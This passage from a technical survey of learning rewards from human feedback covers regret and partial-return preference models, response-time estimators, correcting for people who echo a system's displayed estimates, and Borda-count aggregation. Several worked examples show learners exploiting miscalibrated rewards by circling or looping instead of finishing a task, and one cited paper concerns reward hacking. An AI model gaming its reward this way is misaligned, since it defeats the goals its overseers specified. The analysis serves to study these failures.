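The proof for right-or-wrong marks assumes that a learner that keeps acting correctly can earn 1s forever. If training stops at the goal, that assumption fails, and circling is again worth more than reaching the goal, as in the original dog example. With γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth about 7.0 under these marks, compared with about 3.4 for going home.

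The discount also makes E-COACH less responsive as an attempt goes on. If a robot makes 30 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, feedback given ten seconds into an attempt would have only 5% of the effect it would have had at the start, and a teacher would probably think the robot had stopped responding.

### Recent evidence of shifting standards

In 2025, Ji and Chen attributed the inconsistent ratings of GUIDE's 50 teachers to shifting standards. They expected people to reward exploration early in training and penalise it later, when they wanted the learner to head for the goal. Ji and Chen's own learner did worse when it compared ratings from distant parts of a session.

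But fatigue or carelessness could produce the same inconsistency. Researchers would need to show teachers the same behaviour after different histories, as in the dog experiment, to tell these explanations apart. Metz and colleagues recommend measuring feedback throughout training to find out how much it depends on the policy.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument from human teachers to systems that generate their own rewards for novelty or progress. These rewards also shrink as the learner improves. The survey suggests that such signals are closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward, and raises the question of whether treating them as rewards makes training less stable.

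### When the machine shows its own estimates

Feedback can also depend on what a system has shown the teacher about its data. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that shows people its estimates and asks for their opinion. If people partly repeat those estimates and the system treats their answers as independent knowledge, it counts its training data twice. Chance patterns in the data then look as if a person had confirmed them.

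The task was to predict the star ratings of kitchen products on Amazon from the words in their reviews. The system had only 500 training reviews but 824 possible keywords, so it could easily mistake coincidences for real patterns. For 70 of the keywords, people used a slider to give the probability that the word was relevant to the rating.

Daee and colleagues assumed that people combine their own knowledge with the displayed estimate according to Bayes' rule. The system can then work backwards to recover what they added. If we write a probability p as odds, p / (1 − p), the calculation is

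odds from the person's own knowledge = odds of their answer / odds the system showed

Suppose the system shows 80% and the person answers 90%. The person's odds are 9 and the system's are 4, so the person's own knowledge contributes odds of 9 / 4 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. Combining this with the system's estimate gives the person's answer of 90%. Without the correction, the system would multiply 4 by 9 and reach 97%. If the person left the slider at 80%, the uncorrected system would move to 94% even though the person had added no information.

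Forty-eight students and researchers took part, and Daee and colleagues excluded three who skipped most of the questions or finished implausibly fast. The sliders started at zero for 23 of the remaining participants and at the system's estimates for the other 22. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting the ratings of 4,649 other reviews.

| Condition | Error |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | 1.835 |
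| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the system's estimates, no correction | 1.744 |
| The same answers with the correction | 1.705 |

The correction improved predictions for all 22 people. On average, the improvement was larger for the 12 who said they had taken the estimates into account than for the 10 who said they mostly hadn't.

The correction probably also removed some real knowledge. Among people who saw the system's estimates, the average correlation between their answers and the estimates was 0.46, and the correction reduced it to −0.017. Daee and colleagues took this as a sign of success. But the answers of people who had not seen the estimates still had a correlation of 0.33 with them, presumably because both the people and the system identified some of the relevant words. The correction doesn't distinguish between copying the system and independently agreeing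 with it. It was still useful here because counting the data twice did more harm than discarding some of the agreement.

People also repeat suggestions from language models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and many adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. The models scored higher when graded against the assisted labels, because they were being compared partly with their own suggestions. People did not work faster with suggestions, but they reported more confidence in their answers. The labels were subjective, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

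How much people rely on a suggestion also depends on how the system presents it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences with an AI assistant's help. They tended to trust its verdict too much when it came with a confidence score or with evidence and reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy on sentences the assistant got wrong was not significantly lower than without help. The correction by Daee and colleagues uses only the displayed probability, so it would treat all these cases alike.

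People can double-count evidence too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who shares some evidence with an AI system but treats the system's advice as fully independent. If the overlap is small, the advice always helps. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak system leads to worse decisions than no advice. Dividing out the displayed estimate would not solve this problem, because someone who has read some of the reviews in the training data already shares evidence with the system, even if they ignore the estimate on the screen.

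## The regret model: what people judge when they compare behaviour

COACH treats feedback as a judgement of an action against the learner's current habits. Someone comparing two recordings may apply a stricter standard and judge each one against the best the learner could have done. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed this account of preference comparisons in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and tested it against the usual assumption that people add up the reward collected in each recording.

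### Two ways to score a stretch of behaviour

Researchers often show people short segments of behaviour, not whole attempts. Most methods, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, score a segment by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in it. The difference between two partial returns then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox and colleagues replaced partial return with regret, the amount of reward that the segment's decisions gave up compared with the best possible ones. If actions have no random effects,

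regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

V*(start) is the most reward the learner could collect from where the segment begins, and V*(end) is the most it could still collect from where the segment ends.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. In one three-step segment it walks towards the goal, and in another it walks away.

| Segment | Partial return | V*(start) | V*(end) | Regret |
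|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | −10 | −7 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −3 | −10 | −13 | 6 |

Partial return predicts an even split between the two. With β = 1, regret predicts that people will choose the walk towards the goal 99.8% of the time. Each wrong step adds 2 to the regret, one point for taking it and one for undoing it.

The two models can also rank a pair of segments in opposite orders. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has received no penalty. Another car escapes a crash by scraping the wall and receives a small penalty. Partial return ranks the first car's segment higher, while regret ranks the second car's higher.

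When outcomes are partly random, the regret of one step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the average total reward for taking action a and then acting as well as possible. This is the negative of the advantage, computed for the best policy instead of the current one. Luck doesn't affect regret, so buying a winning lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a losing one, whereas partial return favours buying the winning ticket over not buying one.

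### Which choices reveal the goal

Suppose a learner had unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments of a given length. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that best fits such data has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward function. They proved that the regret model is identifiable, provided people's choices follow regret and the learner can consider any reward function.

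The proof relies on regret having a minimum of zero, which a segment reaches only if every action in it is a best action. No other segment beats a zero-regret segment more than half the time, so the comparisons show which segments have zero regret. Together, these segments contain the best actions for every situation.

Partial return fails this test in three situations, one of which is when people never make mistakes. For example, a person might choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to gain 11 or lose 10. The gamble gains 0.5 on average, but it would lose 0.5 if the prize were 9. Someone who judges by partial return ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from their choices whether the gamble is worthwhile. Random errors would help, because people make fewer of them when the difference in reward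 is larger.

Partial return also fails when the learner's behaviour affects how long a task lasts. If the robot on the grid gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, both three-step segments would score +3 instead of −3. People would still be indifferent between them, but the robot should now avoid the goal forever. Random errors don't help distinguish the two reward functions, because the difference in partial return between the segments is the same under both.

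The remaining failure occurs when segments are a single step long. Their partial return doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the comparisons can't show how much the person cares about later rewards. RLHF for language models usually treats each answer as one step.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk to judge the behaviour of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the trip. Each step subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while a coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars, and people drove the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812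 comparisons from 50 people.

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but both models left a lot unexplained. The average cross-entropy on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made.

In a separate test of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's prospects (the rank correlation was at least 0.3). Partial return can't explain this tendency.

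Learners that assumed regret also needed less data. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, they reached near-optimal driving more often than learners that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both kinds of learner always drove near-optimally. The test gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the comparisons purely to help it cope with trips of different lengths. Without those comparisons, learners that assumed partial return drove worse than if they had moved at random.

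Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most positions, so the regret model did well even though people could not always recognise the best action. But the van's moves had no random effects, so the study can't show whether people judge the quality of a decision or how well it turned out.

Regret also takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to work out the best possible behaviour again whenever it revises its estimate of the reward. Knox and colleagues used an approximation for a reward function with only six adjustable numbers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts that regret predicts people's choices better, but avoids calculating it in more realistic tasks by comparing whole attempts. This makes it harder for the learner to tell which part of an attempt was good.

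### When a learner mistakes regret for reward

Many systems still assume partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that if people actually judge by regret, such a system learns an estimate of each step's regret with the sign reversed, and treats it as the reward. On the grid, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, although the true reward is −1 for both.

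If these scores are exact, the mistake doesn't change which policies are best. The best action in every situation scores 0 and anything worse scores below 0, so the learner gets the highest total by always choosing a best action. It may also learn faster, since each score shows immediately whether the action was a best one. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from estimates of these scores than from the true reward.

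However, comparing segments of equal length can't determine the scores exactly, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the comparisons. If the learner's scores are all 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal earns +1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Stepping back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, so the robot will never finish, like the virtual dog in its loop. Scores that are too low can make a learner end a task that it should continue.

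The learner can avoid this by always picking the highest-scoring action instead of adding up future scores. Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 simulated runs, and performance differed in 75. In 73 of these, they could predict the better approach from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the learner should finish the task.

They also found a partial remedy that keeps the usual method, which is to let some segments continue past the end of the task with zero reward for the extra steps. This moved the score of the best action in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way.

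For language models, both interpretations lead to the same training procedure. RLHF usually scores each answer separately and ignores rewards from later turns in the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but an advantage already includes the answer's effect on later turns, so the model can be trained to give the highest-scoring answer. This is an attractive explanation of why the method works, but the 2023 experiments used only synthetic comparisons, so they don't show that annotators judge answers this way.

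*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses regret without fitting a reward model. It replaces the advantage of each action with the logarithm of the policy's probability of taking it, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret model to models that reason in steps. It argues that people often prefer an unfinished attempt that has earned no reward yet if they expect it to end well.

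### What the person believes

The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, showed how this assumption can fail. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right, but prefers that it move left because they wrongly believe a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right. A learner that assumes the regret model and knows the real layout will infer that the person wants something on the left.

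Marklund and Van Roy proposed scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus V(end). V(end) is the return the person expects after the segment ends, whether or not that expectation is correct. The learner estimates the rewards and V together, so the mistaken belief affects V and the reward stays on the treasure.

They tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who had the same goal but different beliefs about whether the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly eight times as many as in the delivery study. Comparing segments that ended in the same place made learning faster, because V(end) then cancels out. *SP3O* (2026) also describes a model between partial return and regret, which counts the value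 of what comes next but assumes less knowledge of how the environment works.

People's expectations may also depend on how capable they think the learner is. A skilled driver can safely overtake where a beginner should wait, so the same manoeuvre may look good or reckless depending on how skilled people think the driver is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) proposed that such beliefs play a key part in the preferences people give, and asked which beliefs about the learner annotators should ideally hold.

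### Changing how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to conform to a preference model instead of looking for a better-fitting one. They tested three interventions in the delivery task, each with one version for partial return and one for regret.

The simplest intervention displayed each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of these quantities, told them to base their choices on it and let them practise with feedback. The last intervention changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or "reflects better decision-making" (for regret).

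The table shows how often the intended model correctly predicted people's choices, first in the control group and then with the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed quantities | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
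| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Regret predicted the control group's preferences better than partial return did in all four experiments, which supports the earlier finding. This also left less room for training on regret to improve the predictions. In the different task, people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, so fatigue may explain why their training had no effect.

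These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although most groups had only nine or ten people, who each made about 50 choices. In the question experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded 33 of 60 people for poor comprehension or inattention.

If the wording of a question can make people judge in a known way, engineers don't need to work out how people would judge otherwise. Changing the wording also takes little effort. Displaying the quantities is impractical because it requires the reward function that the comparisons are meant to reveal.

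But answers that fit the model better aren't necessarily more useful. People trained on partial return followed it closely, yet algorithms that learned from their choices did comparatively badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Someone who follows partial return strictly will judge the two walks on the grid equal, which gives the robot no information about which way to go.

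Training can also replace people's judgement with the designer's. The researchers told one group that the path with the higher score so far was always better. They later asked how often people agreed with this rule, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the equivalent rule in the regret group. So some people were giving answers they didn't fully agree with, and nobody could tell this from the labels alone.

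Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. Their experiments can't really test whether the goals stay the same, because participants received the goal as a list of rewards. An annotator judging a chatbot's advice has no such list, and a question about decision-making might change what they consider important.

A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the delivery task with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the van ended up, including any effect of luck. Instead, the only significant change was towards regret, which excludes luck.

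The researchers suggest that collecting answers to both kinds of question may be useful. A learner could learn more from both than from either alone. For example, it could learn from judgements of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements of decisions that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

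## Response times: how strongly a person prefers

An annotator who picks answer A over answer B may find A far better or only slightly better, but the label is the same either way. Knowing the strength of the preference helps a learner judge whether a gamble is worthwhile. It also helps fill in missing comparisons. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they should prefer B to C, and the learner can infer this without asking them.

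The Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it. This works poorly when each pair gets only one answer, as is typical in RLHF, and when preferences are so strong that nearly every choice goes the same way. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost everything it recommends, so the shop can't tell from the skips which products they nearly bought.

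Asking people how strongly they prefer something takes extra effort, and their ratings can be unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people rated one answer as "slightly better" or "much better" than another. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

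Response times might also show how strongly a person prefers an option, with almost no extra effort, because people tend to decide faster when they have a clear favourite. TAMER, by contrast, corrected for the delay before a signal rather than using it as evidence.

### The drift-diffusion model

The standard account of such decisions in psychology and neuroscience is the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to work by Roger Ratcliff in 1978. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until they have enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, which equals the difference in value between the options. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way. If it reaches +a the person picks the first option, and if it reaches −a they pick the second. A cautious person has a higher barrier a. The model gives

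P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape. If the options are equally good, v is zero and the mean time is a². With a = 1, the model predicts the following:

| Difference in value (v) | Chance of picking the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better option) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
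| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As v rises from 2 to 4, the choices barely change, but the mean response time halves. Choices are more informative when preferences are weak. As v rises from 0 to 0.5, the mean response time falls by only 8%, while the chance of picking the better option rises from 50% to 73%.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so a more cautious person looks more rational. As with β and reward differences, only the product of a and v can be estimated from choices alone. Someone with a = 2 and v = 0.5 picks the better option 88.1% of the time, as often as someone with a = 1 and v = 1. But the more cautious person takes 3.05 units of time on average, four times as long as the other.

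To combine the two kinds of data, we can code the first option as +1 and the second as −1. The mean choice is then the probability of the first option minus the probability of the second, which works out as tanh(av). Dividing by the mean time gives

mean choice / mean decision time = tanh(av) / [(a/v) × tanh(av)] = v/a

This result also has a simple explanation. The evidence always ends at +a or −a, so its mean final value is a times the mean choice. Because the noise averages out, this value must also equal v times the mean decision time. Setting the two expressions equal gives the same ratio.

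The learner therefore gets the difference in value on a scale set by the person's caution, which is enough to rank options for that one person.

### Learning from choices and times

Li and colleagues used this ratio in a preference-based bandit, a learner that chooses which pairs to show a person and tries to find the best option within a limited time. They assumed an option's value is a weighted sum of known features. For each pair, the method divides the sum of the ±1 choices by the total decision time. It then estimates the weights from these ratios by linear regression.

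Their analysis shows why choices alone are inefficient when preferences are strong. The information in a choice depends on its variance, which at a = 1 is 0.071 for v = 2 and 0.0013 for v = 4. The learner would therefore need about 50 times as many answers about a pair with v = 4 to reach the same precision. When the learner also uses response times, the corresponding bound depends on the mean decision time, which only halves between v = 2 and v = 4. A learner that uses only choices could concentrate on close pairs, but people take longer to answer those, and the learner doesn't know in advance which pairs are close.

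To test the method, Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three data sets of human choices and response times, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. Using response times consistently reduced how often the learner settled on the wrong option. However, the simulated participants followed the model exactly, so the test shows how much response times help if the model is right.

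In RLHF each pair may get only one answer, so there is no average time to divide by. A learner could train a second model to predict the mean time for each pair, but any error in that prediction would distort the rewards. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that is less sensitive to this error. With a = 1, it is

loss = [choice − (time − t̂) × r̃ − r × t̂]²

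Here r is the reward difference the learner is fitting, t̂ is the predicted mean time for the pair, and r̃ is a rough estimate of the reward difference, obtained from choices alone.

Suppose the true difference is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482, but the learner predicts a mean time of 0.6. Dividing 0.964 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 1.61, which is 20% too low. If the rough estimate is 1.8, the new loss has its minimum at 1.96, which is only 2% too low. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and the rough estimate.

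Sawarni and colleagues proved that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. They simulated the response times in all their experiments, including one that used real prompts and generated images from the Pick-a-Pic data set.

In one test with 2,000 pairs and a high barrier (a = 2.5), the new loss halved the mean squared error in the estimated rewards, from 20.2 to 10.1. It reduced the reward lost by picking the wrong option by only 18%, compared with 16% for the simpler method of plugging in a predicted time.

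Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, found a loss that avoids predicting the mean time:

loss = ½ × time × g² − choice × g

The learner fits g, its estimate of v/a, by minimizing a loss. The average loss over many answers is lowest when g equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. The learner can add up the loss over different pairs, even if nobody answers the same pair twice.

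The method also works despite one known fault of the basic model. The model implies that fast and slow answers are equally accurate for a given pair, but in difficult tasks people's errors are often faster than their correct answers. Psychologists account for this by letting the evidence start at a random point instead of zero. Echenique and colleagues proved that the ratio is still v/a if these starting points average zero.

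One test of the method used real response times from 100 people, who chose between a sum of money today and $10 later. A separate model for each person was trained on 100 choices and tested on about 40 others. These models predicted 6.3% of the test choices wrongly, compared with 7.5% for models trained on choices alone, or about one fewer error for every two people.

The drift-diffusion model fit the response times themselves less convincingly. About 95% of the times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the model were exactly right, roughly 70–85% would, so people's times probably varied less than it predicts.

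### When people differ in speed

People make choices at different speeds. Suppose Ana takes 4 seconds over an easy choice and 8 over a hard one, while Ben takes 12 and 24. If a learner pools their times, Ana's preference in the hard choice looks stronger than Ben's in the easy one.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoided this by comparing times only within groups where they should be comparable, such as one annotator's answers. They also used only the order of the times. The method assumes that faster answers within a group reflect stronger preferences, but it doesn't assume a particular formula relating speed to strength.

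For each group, ResponseRank lists the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy entry with a reward difference of zero at the end. Training adjusts the reward model to make this order likely. The probability of an order is the product of the probabilities of picking each entry next from those that remain. At each step, the probability of picking an entry is proportional to exp(s), where s is its reward difference.

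Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answers in two comparisons leads of 2 and 1. If the first comparison was faster, the probability of the observed order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.49

If the second was faster, the probability is only 0.22, so training would push the two leads towards the opposite order. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so comparisons without a recorded time can go into the same training run.

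In simulations with five groups that worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match the performance of learning from choices alone. When drift-diffusion models generated the answers, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for learning from choices alone. Pooling response times across groups, which ignores their differences in speed, reduced accuracy to 69.9%, lower than when response times weren't used at all.

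### Averaging people who disagree

The methods above assume that everyone whose answers they combine has the same preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that response times can reveal the average preference of a group whose members differ, even if the annotators are anonymous and each answers only once.

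Suppose 30% of annotators strongly prefer answer A (v = 4) and 70% slightly prefer answer B (v = −0.5), all with a = 1. The average preference is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85 in favour of A. But only 48.8% of people choose A, so the Bradley–Terry model gives almost a tie, slightly favouring B. Collecting more choices would not help, because a group in which everybody was nearly indifferent would produce the same split.

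Response times distinguish these groups. In the mixed group, people who choose A take 0.51 units of time on average and those who choose B take 0.92. The model predicts that the two averages would be equal if everybody had the same preference.

The ratio of mean choice to mean time gives −0.03 here, not the average preference, because people with weak preferences take longer and so account for more of the total time. Echenique and colleagues derived a weight for each response time. At a = 1, an answer that takes 0.25 units has a weight of 3.0, one that takes 0.5 has a weight of 1.0, and one that takes 1.0 has a weight of only 0.16. Multiplying each ±1 choice by its weight and averaging the results gives the average preference, whatever the mix of people. They also showed how to estimate the barrier from the response times, mainly the fastest ones.

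In their simulations, the choice-only method's error stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the new method's error kept falling. They also used the money-now-or-later data, treating 98 participants as anonymous. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. On a measure where 1 means the estimate points in exactly the right direction, the new method reached about 0.998 and the choice-only method about 0.994. Both scores were very close to 1, so this data set left the new method little room to improve the estimate.

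The main weakness is assuming that everyone has the same barrier. Someone who decides hastily, perhaps because the job pays per comparison, looks like someone with strong preferences and gets more influence on the average. Echenique and colleagues present response time as a way to compare how much different people care, which votes alone don't show, but the comparison is only fair if people are equally cautious.

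### Reading, distraction and careless clicks

Response times also include time not spent deciding. Most of these methods subtract a "non-decision time", during which the person takes in the options, and often treat it as constant. That seems reasonable when people compare two pictures of snacks, but Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text when people judge language.

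Suppose an annotator reads two long answers for 120 seconds and then takes 2 seconds to choose between them, and 99% of people would make the same choice. For another pair, the annotator reads for 20 seconds and decides in 4.5, and people split 70–30. If the learner divides by decision time alone, the first preference appears about 5.5 times as strong as the second. If it divides by total time, including reading, the first appears only half as strong.

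Li and colleagues found that not knowing the non-decision time made little difference, but their simulations used the same non-decision time for every question a person answered. The loss proposed by Sawarni and colleagues is also robust to small errors in this time, but two minutes of unaccounted reading would be a large error.

Subtracting an estimated reading time would help only if reading and deciding were separate. Someone may reject an answer after its first sentence, or change their mind when they find a factual mistake in the last paragraph. The second case violates the model's assumption that evidence drifts at a constant rate.

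Distraction makes strong preferences look weak. If a person makes twenty decisions of 5 seconds each and a phone call interrupts one of them for ten minutes, the total time rises from 100 to 700 seconds and the estimated strength falls to a seventh of its value. ResponseRank is less affected because it only moves the interrupted comparison to the bottom of its group. Li and colleagues warn that attention varies among crowdworkers and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable responses, but this would lose much of the cost advantage of using response times.

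Careless fast clicks are more harmful, because these methods treat them as strong preferences. The estimator for mixed groups is especially sensitive to them. In the example with an average preference of 0.85, suppose A always appears first and 5% of annotators click the first answer after 0.05 units of time. Each of these clicks has a weight of about 19, so together they add 0.95 to the estimate, more than the true average. Showing the answers in random order would make the clicks cancel out on average, but they would still add a lot of noise and make the barrier look lower than it is.

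Kaufmann and colleagues tested real annotation times from people judging language-model answers in MultiPref, the data set from the RGPO study. They grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length, and trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ranked the data by other signals for comparison. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on data from outside MultiPref.

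| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times worked no better than a random order, and worse than training on choices alone. The method did work when it used agreement among annotators instead, which raised the score by 3 points. However, that version used all four annotators' judgements of each pair, while the choice-only model was trained on just one.

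Kaufmann and colleagues think the response times failed because they included more than the time taken to choose. Annotators also had to state how strong their preference was, rate several qualities and justify their answers. A fairer test would record when annotators made their choice, before asking them anything else. It would still have to account for reading time, which may make up most of the response time when the answers are long.

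## Distributional preference learning: people who want different things

When annotators want different things, a reward model trained on their pooled labels still gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents and proposed predicting a range of scores instead.

They give the example of a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but a poorer student may never find out how to pay for college.

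The customer's income here is hidden context, which Siththaranjan and colleagues define as any information that affects a judgement but doesn't reach the reward model. It can be who the annotator is, information the annotator has but the system lacks, or the criterion in the annotator's instructions. It also includes random mistakes, so annotator error rates are a special case.

In their notation, the value u(a, z) of an option a depends on the hidden context z. The learner never sees z, only how often people choose one option over another:

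P(A preferred to B) = share of contexts z in which u(A, z) > u(B, z)

Ties count as half.

### The Borda count

An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a similar voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks options in the order of their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a score for each option that training can set independently of the others.

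Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. Training ends when no small change to any score would reduce the cross-entropy. For option A, the effect of a small change is proportional to the gap between A's predicted average win rate and its actual one, so at the end the two must be equal:

average over all options c of σ(r(A) − r(c)) = Borda count of A

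Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. If we count an option as beating itself half the time, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

The Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose 60% of people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.9, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone picks the answer they value more, X wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.41 higher than Y. But X's average value is 0.6, compared with 0.94 for Y. The majority would lose very little by getting Y, but the reward model can't learn this from their choices.

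Mistakes would help here. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with β below about 16, the 60% would pick Y by mistake often enough for Y to rank first.

With three options, the Borda winner can also lose a direct vote, for example when 55% of people rank the options A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Wins against the others | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
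| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% | −0.99 |

The fitted scores rank B first, although most people prefer A to B. They predict that 63% of people would choose B over A, when only 45% do. Although the predictions are wrong for each pair, they are right on average. For example, A's predicted win rates are 37% against B and 73% against the other option, which average to the correct 55%.

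B isn't obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

### What else affects the ranking

The result depends on which alternatives people see. In the three-option example, if A and B are equally common in the data and C makes up less than 10% of it, A comes first instead of B. More data would not remove this effect. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated how much each political group valued each of the four answers. The Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was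 no group's favourite. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the winner.

Language models make this problem worse because they often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Ten paraphrases of C would count as ten alternatives that B always beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

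Developers often reduce several labels to a majority vote before training. This replaces the Borda count with a rule that ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A would then win because it beats both B and C, so a routine step in data cleaning can change which answer the chatbot learns to give.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B's Borda count would fall to 45% and A would win with 55%.

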